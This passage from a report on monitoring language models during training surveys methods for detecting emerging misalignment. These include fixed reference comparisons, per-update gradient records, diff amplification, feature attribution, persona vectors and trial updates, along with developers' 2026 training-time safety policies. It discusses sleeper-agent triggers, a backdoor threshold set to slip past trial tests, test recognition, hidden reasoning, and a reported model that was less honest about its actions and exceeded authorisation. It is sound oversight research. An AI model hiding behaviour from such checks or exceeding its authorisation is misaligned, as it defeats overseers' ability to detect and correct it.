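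The objection doesn't explain every case. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a difference between average losses, which involves no cut-off, and it still rose within a narrow window. In grokking, both the test loss and the error rate fell sharply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities stay at chance until the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous measures.

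A smooth measure can warn an overseer of a jump only if the overseer knows to track it beforehand. Some dangers are also all-or-nothing. A deceptive plan, for example, may be harmless unless every step succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump need not reflect a sudden internal change, but what the model can accomplish may still change just as suddenly.

### How many updates the changes took

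The table gives the number of updates for the changes that the studies date most clearly. It also gives the sample spacing, which limits how precisely anyone can date a change.

| Study | Change | Updates it took | Updates between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | Induction heads form | About 2,000 | 50 |
| Olsson and colleagues, most larger models | Induction heads form | About 2,400 | About 2,000 to 4,000 |
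| Nanda and colleagues | Arithmetic circuit forms | About 8,000 | Stages dated to the nearest 100 or so |
| Nanda and colleagues | Test loss falls | About 4,600 | Stages dated to the nearest 100 or so |
| Ge and colleagues | Most features begin to form | Somewhere between updates 512 and 2,000 | 488, then 1,000 |
| Ge and colleagues | A late feature appears abruptly | Anywhere from 1 to nearly 14,000 | Up to nearly 14,000 |
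| *Crosscoding Through Time* | Features become more abstract | Up to about 134,000 | About 134,000 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Misalignment becomes detectable | At most 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Nadaf | Estimated push towards misaligned answers | Present at the first update | 6 checkpoints in 375 updates |

If a measure passes through intermediate values at several samples, no single update can have made the whole change. This rules out a one-update jump for induction heads in the small models and for grokking. One update could still have contributed much more than the updates around it, since even in the best-documented case 50 updates passed between samples.

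When a change falls entirely between two samples, the samples can't show whether a single update caused it. This is true of most of the abrupt changes in Pythia, and of the point at which misalignment becomes detectable in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning case is much more suggestive because the gap between samples is only a few updates. One update is about 2.5% of a 40-update run, but only 0.0007% of Pythia's pretraining. If single updates ever change ordinary models dramatically, this is more likely to happen in short fine-tuning runs with large models than in the middle of pretraining.

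None of these studies shows a complicated new mechanism arising in one update. The mechanisms researchers have followed from an early stage took thousands of updates to form. The fastest changes occurred in models that had already been through long pretraining, where an update could build on earlier ones.

### Whether anyone could have seen the precursor

Slow formation helps an overseer only if the overseer knows what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the mechanism in the finished network and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could calculate their two losses only after finding the five frequencies, which they did by analysing the trained network. They also say that their measures could not have predicted when the test loss would fall.

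The sum of the squared weights fell steadily while the arithmetic circuit formed, and anyone could have calculated it during the run without understanding the circuit. But a falling sum shows only that something is changing, and it would look much the same whether the network was learning arithmetic or something its developers would want to stop.

Crosscoders also depend on hindsight, because they learn their features from early and late checkpoints together. A feature that is barely present at update 2,000 may be identifiable only because the crosscoder was also trained on the checkpoint from update 100,000. An overseer with only the checkpoints up to update 2,000 might not have found it.

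Finding a mechanism in one model can help developers detect it in the next. Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, and any developer can now run this test at any point in training. This approach works because induction heads appear in many different models. It would be much less useful for a dangerous mechanism that nobody had yet seen in a finished model, or one that took a different form each time.

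The clearest advance warnings come from fine-tuning, where the relevant structure already exists. Nadaf extracted the persona directions before fine-tuning began, and the estimate for the first update needed only the starting weights and the data. But that estimate would have been a poor alarm. Adjusted for the size of the update, harmless chat data pushed the model more strongly towards the misaligned answers than insecure code did, so an overseer who stopped training whenever the reading was high would have stopped the harmless run first.

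## Detecting structure while it is being added

An alarm based on a single update is unreliable, partly because one update usually changes a model by much less than the error in measuring it. An overseer can do better by choosing carefully which versions of the model to compare.

### Keeping a fixed reference

Suppose an overseer measures a trait, such as how often a model flatters its users, after every update. The trait rises by 0.001 per update, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.01. The difference between two measurements includes the error from both, so its standard error is √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014. Consecutive versions therefore differ by only 0.07 standard errors, which is too little to distinguish from chance, but versions 100 updates apart differ by about 7, which chance would almost never produce.

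An overseer who compares each version only with the one before it could approve every update while the trait climbs from 0 to 1 over 1,000 updates. To detect the change from one update as reliably as the change over 100 updates, the overseer would have to repeat each measurement 10,000 times. Keeping one old copy of the model for comparison takes far less work. If the overseer has already measured all 101 versions across those 100 updates, fitting a straight line to the results works even better, with an estimated slope about 29 standard errors from zero.

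Small steps therefore help only an overseer who keeps a fixed reference. If each new version only has to resemble the last approved one, the standard drifts along with the model.

Comparing neighbouring versions is still better for sudden changes. If the trait jumped by 0.1 in one update, the versions on either side would differ by 7 standard errors, and the overseer would know which batch was responsible. A comparison across 100 updates would show the jump just as clearly but leave 100 batches to investigate.

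Comparing copies that are further apart in training also picks up more harmless change. Over 100 updates on ordinary text, a model gets slightly better at thousands of things, and a raw comparison will mostly show those improvements. The overseer therefore has to choose the right thing to measure as well as the right copy to keep. For the contract model, accuracy on ordinary contracts would be the wrong measure, however many versions the overseer kept.

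### A record of every update

Some researchers prefer to study models during training because a finished model might contain structure that no practical inspection could reveal. In the most direct test of this idea, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023), Robert Krzyzanowski trained a language model with 12.2 million weights and recorded how each update changed it.

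The model had three layers and learned from a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Each update used 20 passages of 35 tokens, and five passes through the data took about 14,600 updates. The record filled 882 gigabytes, although the model would fit into about 50 megabytes. But the record left out the large matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. Judging by the published dimensions, these matrices hold about 11 million of the model's weights, so the record covered less than a tenth of the model.

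The record was so large because it stored a separate change for every passage. Krzyzanowski had first tried to relate the weight changes to whole batches, but this was too noisy, and he could find no relationship between the weights that moved and the 20 passages in the batch. He therefore split each update into its parts:

weight change = change due to passage 1 + change due to passage 2 + … + change due to passage 20.

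The split is this simple because he used plain gradient descent. With Adam, it would have been much harder to tell which passage caused each change.

Krzyzanowski then kept only the largest weight changes in each update. For each weight that stood out, he collected the passages that had changed it and looked for words unusually common in them. One weight's list included "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", which all come from sport. Weights that stood out often belonged to the same neuron (a single unit in a layer), so he grouped them by neuron and tested each neuron by switching it off.

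The method flagged 46 neurons, 23 of which showed some link to particular words. One was linked to "war". In 232 cases, the model predicted "war" with the neuron on, with it off, or both ways, and switching the neuron off changed the prediction in 56% of them. Krzyzanowski could not have found this neuron from activations alone, because it was not among the most or least active neurons on that word. The training record therefore contained useful information that was hard to get from the finished model.

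However, the links the method found were often weak or nonspecific. Switching off the same neuron changed predictions of "film" slightly more often than predictions of "war", although the method had not connected the neuron with "film". Another neuron, linked to sport, affected only 14% of the cases involving "season". The 23 neurons were less than 2% of those in the layers he studied, and all were in the last layer. The method failed in the first two layers and for attention heads, so it could not have traced an induction head.

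A method that looks for large weight changes can also miss structure spread across many weights. If a feature's direction has length 1 and is spread evenly over 200 neurons, its component on each neuron is only about 0.07. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* acknowledges that such a feature could build up through changes too small to tell from noise. This possibility is worth taking seriously because PaLM 2 retained a new text even after Sun and colleagues cancelled the largest weight changes.

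### Attempts at a larger scale

Krzyzanowski estimated that a full example-by-example record for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, would take about 490 exabytes, or 490 billion gigabytes. He argued that existing databases could hold this much and compression could reduce it.

For the largest Pythia model, saving a copy after every update would take 3.4 million gigabytes, and recording each sequence separately would take roughly a thousand times as much. Recording each batch instead would take much less space than recording each sequence. But if batches of 20 short passages were already too noisy to interpret, batches of 1,024 long ones would probably be worse.

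Krzyzanowski planned to extend the work with a grant from Hubinger, his former mentor, through the funding platform Manifund. He proposed 50 to 60 training runs to trace how induction heads and other known mechanisms form. He reproduced the formation of induction heads but then ran into an engineering bottleneck. In 2024 he announced that he would spend the funds on a related project about how fine-tuning builds the trigger in a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a particular cue appears. The new project could use larger models, but a fine-tuning run is much shorter than pretraining.

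It takes fewer resources to calculate a few summaries at regular intervals and discard the rest. *TRACE* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) presents a toolkit that does this. The toolkit uses probes, which are small classifiers that test whether a model's activations contain a particular kind of information. It also estimates how many independent directions the activations use and how sharply curved the loss is.

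Aljaafari and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on a two-layer model trained on 50,000 artificial sentences over 70,000 updates. The probes could soon identify the actor and the action in a sentence, but their confidence about places kept fluctuating. Several dips in confidence coincided with shifts in the other two measures. However, researchers must choose what each probe detects, and the other measures show only that something is changing. The model was also tiny. In models with billions of weights, researchers have mostly compared copies saved during training, as Ge and colleagues did with Pythia.

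### Amplifying a difference in outputs

Comparing the answers of two saved copies of a model is a slow way to detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make rare changes more common. The tester runs the versions before and after training on the same text and exaggerates the difference between their logits:

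amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before).

The tester samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. α sets the strength of the amplification. Suppose training raises the odds of a harmful word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, amplification applies the same hundredfold increase again and raises the odds to 1 in 10.

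The table gives the share of answers that showed the unwanted behaviour in Goodfire's three experiments.

| Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

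In the first experiment, the model gave harmful answers to a question about an unhappy marriage, so this is a rare form of emergent misalignment. Goodfire diluted the bad advice because real training data is more likely to be mostly sound with a little contamination than uniformly bad. If 1 in 30 answers is harmful, a tester needs about 90 attempts to have the same 95% chance of seeing one.

The second experiment is the most relevant to monitoring because it detected the change during training. The model was asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. It refused in all 50,000 attempts before the run and complied about once in 100 after the full run. At 5% of the way through, amplified sampling already showed the change clearly, while ordinary sampling found nothing.

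This result is roughly a straight-line forecast. If the logits kept changing at the same rate, the difference at the end of the run would be 20 times the difference 5% of the way through. Setting α to 20 multiplies that earlier difference by 21. The amplified model complied about four times as often as the finished model, so the forecast correctly predicted the behaviour but overestimated its frequency. Goodfire warns about this overestimation and recommends the method only for detection. A straight-line forecast will also miss anything that starts to develop later in the run.

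The sleeper agent result may depend on the model's imperfections. Its builders trained it to write a hostile phrase only after a trigger, but it occasionally wrote the phrase without one, even before amplification. Goodfire calls for better test models for this reason. For the contract model, amplification would help if learning to omit the clause after "copper lantern" had also made the omission slightly more likely in other contracts.

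Amplification cannot find structure that has no effect on the outputs being compared. If a network acquires a detector that no later layer uses, the logits are the same before and after, so multiplying their difference by any α gives zero.

The amplification method is also poorly suited to comparing versions of a model only one update apart. To forecast a 1,000-update run from its first update, α would have to be about 1,000, which would also magnify the peculiarities of that one batch. Goodfire notes that raising α makes the text less coherent. All these results are preliminary, come from Goodfire and cover only a few small models and prompts.

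### Tracing a behaviour to internal features

Testers who find an unwanted behaviour may want to know which internal features cause it. OpenAI's researchers previously compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked out the sparse autoencoder features whose activity changed most. But a feature can become much more active without affecting the unwanted behaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoided this problem by working with the misaligned model alone. It sometimes answered the same prompt well and sometimes badly, so they could look for the features that made the bad answer more likely than the good one. For each feature and each token of the prompt, they calculated

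attribution ≈ −(slope of the answer's loss along the feature) × (feature's activity − its average activity).

Suppose one feature is 3 units above its average and the slope of the loss with respect to it is −0.2. Its attribution is 0.6, meaning that returning the feature to its average would raise the loss on that answer by about 0.6. Another feature is 10 units above its average, but its slope is only −0.01, so its attribution is 0.1. A search for unusual activity would pick the second feature, although the first matters more to the answer.

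This is also a first-order estimate, but applied to activations instead of weights. It saves a great deal of computing because measuring the effects directly would require a separate run for each of about 2 million features. Like the estimate for weights, it can be badly wrong if the slope changes along the way.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied the method to a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They used 35 pairs of good and bad answers to select the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. They then strengthened or suppressed each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of these features could change the level of misalignment than in another set of 100, which they selected by comparing activity in two models.

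They repeated the procedure with 148 pairs from a model that was too ready to endorse its users' beliefs. The same feature ranked first both times. It responds to heated political argument, and strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

These increases came from strengthening the feature in separate models that did not have the problems, so those models must already have contained it. This agrees with Nadaf's evidence that harmful fine-tuning partly activates existing structure. An overseer looking only for new features could miss the strengthening of an existing one.

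The method needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it can only explain behaviour that testers have already seen. Amplified sampling could supply some examples of rare behaviour. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing believe attribution works best on answers the model itself produced, and amplified answers come from a mixture of two models.

### Directions chosen in advance

An overseer who already knows which trait to worry about can choose a direction before training and measure how far the model's activations move along it. Anthropic's persona vectors, described in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), are an example. The researchers prompt a model to display a trait, such as flattery or malice, and then to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two conditions. They found that when fine-tuning moved a model's activations along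 such a vector, the model tended to display the trait more strongly.

A persona vector from the original model solves both problems in the flattery example, because it is a fixed reference and measures a quantity chosen for its meaning. Small movements along it add up, even if no single update moves the model noticeably. Over a long run, however, the model may come to represent the trait differently. Ge and colleagues found that most features in Pythia turned almost perpendicular to their old directions early in pretraining. After such a turn, the old vector would barely measure the trait. This is probably less of a problem in fine-tuning, because it changes the model less.

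In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that does not require choosing a trait. They ran a model on unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, and took the difference between the two sets of activations at the first few tokens. When they added this difference back to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An overseer could use this method to learn what a model had been fine-tuned on without seeing the data.

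But narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are unusually easy to detect. If thousands of examples concern one subject, they push the activations in much the same direction whatever text the model is processing. Minder and colleagues suspected that overfitting caused the traces, and found that mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect comparisons of activity to reveal fewer of the relevant features after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once.

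This objection applies to much of the evidence, because researchers usually create their test models by narrow fine-tuning. A pretraining batch of 2 million tokens covers many subjects, and each one's trace would be much fainter. Goodfire's experiment with 5% bad advice is a partial answer, since amplification still worked when most of the data was sound. But amplification worked there by finding harmful answers, and a model with well-hidden structure might not give any.

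### Trial updates

All these comparisons measure changes that have already happened. The fragile models of Bakman and colleagues passed ordinary tests and then misbehaved after one harmless update, so detecting them requires a different test. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certifying a model requires examining its weights, the update rule or its behaviour after an update. A tester can check behaviour after an update by copying the model, applying a trial update to the copy and repeating the safety tests.

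Developers who are still training a model know its next update, so they can test the model with that exact update applied and keep the update only if the model passes. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. A test with 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would require the model to generate 5 million tokens per update, more than twice as many as in a Pythia batch. Developers would probably have to run a short test after each update and the full test much less often.

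Choosing trial updates is harder for a developer who releases a model for others to fine-tune. The trials should include the kinds of data that users are likely to choose, since the fragile Llama model's collapse depended on the batch's contents. They should also vary the step size and the optimizer, and cover both full training and low-rank adapters. Ten datasets, three step sizes, two optimizers and two choices of trainable weights already make 120 combinations. Some trials should also run for many updates, because a model may not fail until the fiftieth.

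No finite set of trials can guarantee that the next update is safe. Suppose a certain weight starts at 0, and a hidden behaviour switches on when it rises above 1. The tester tries all 120 combinations, and none raises the weight above 0.8, so the model passes. Another batch that moves the weight 1.5 times as far would bring it to 1.2 and trigger the behaviour. A builder who knew the trial batches could set the threshold just above the highest value they produce.

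With a proven limit on how steeply behaviour can change, one successful trial would clear all sufficiently similar updates. There would still be far too many updates to try, because ten trial points along each of 20 independent directions make 10²⁰ combinations, and an update can move a single weight matrix in many more than 20 directions. Each trial also runs only a finite set of output tests, so it would miss a behaviour that requires both an update and a secret phrase unless the tester happened to supply both.

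A tester with access to the weights could instead search for the most damaging short update by moving the weights in whichever direction most raises the probability of a harmful answer. Most models would probably fail this test eventually, since even a few harmful examples can remove a model's safeguards. The tester could therefore get a more useful result by comparing the length of the shortest damaging update across models.

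Trial updates are still worth making because they can catch fragility that common kinds of training data would trigger, and these failures are the most likely to affect users.

### What developers check during training

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller runs.

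In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

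The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Because such a threshold is fixed, even a slow drift will eventually cross it. Recognising tests is also a precursor of deceptive alignment, but a model that can do it may already behave differently during the other tests.

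The guidelines also advise against showing a model's written reasoning to the automated graders that help set its reward. Penalising suspicious reasoning could hide the behaviour instead of removing it, as could training against transparency tools. OpenAI recommends monitoring training runs live for dangerous actions, with a system that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

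OpenAI also wants developers to have checkpoints from frontier training runs try to break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run. This shows whether a sandbox can hold a model of that strength, but it reveals little about what training has added to the model since the last checkpoint.

Two other items in the guidelines, listed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, are more relevant to gradual change: alignment tests outside the training run and the ability to roll a model back. He also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with the older GPT-6 Astra and found the newer model less honest about its own actions and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. OpenAI cancelled the newer model's release but hoped to start new reinforcement learning runs from the same base model. The comparison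 caught the decline before release, but it could not show which updates were responsible because it was between two release candidates.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews are much further apart than the checkpoints of a training run. During training, OpenAI also evaluates how reliably a monitor could detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training among the company's main methods, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

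Outside assessors are beginning to examine training too. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November and offered them access to model checkpoints and training data as each assessment requires. He objects that this falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

One of the four, Apollo Research, will receive selected checkpoints and investigate whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. Another is Goodfire, whose main task includes monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the models' internals.
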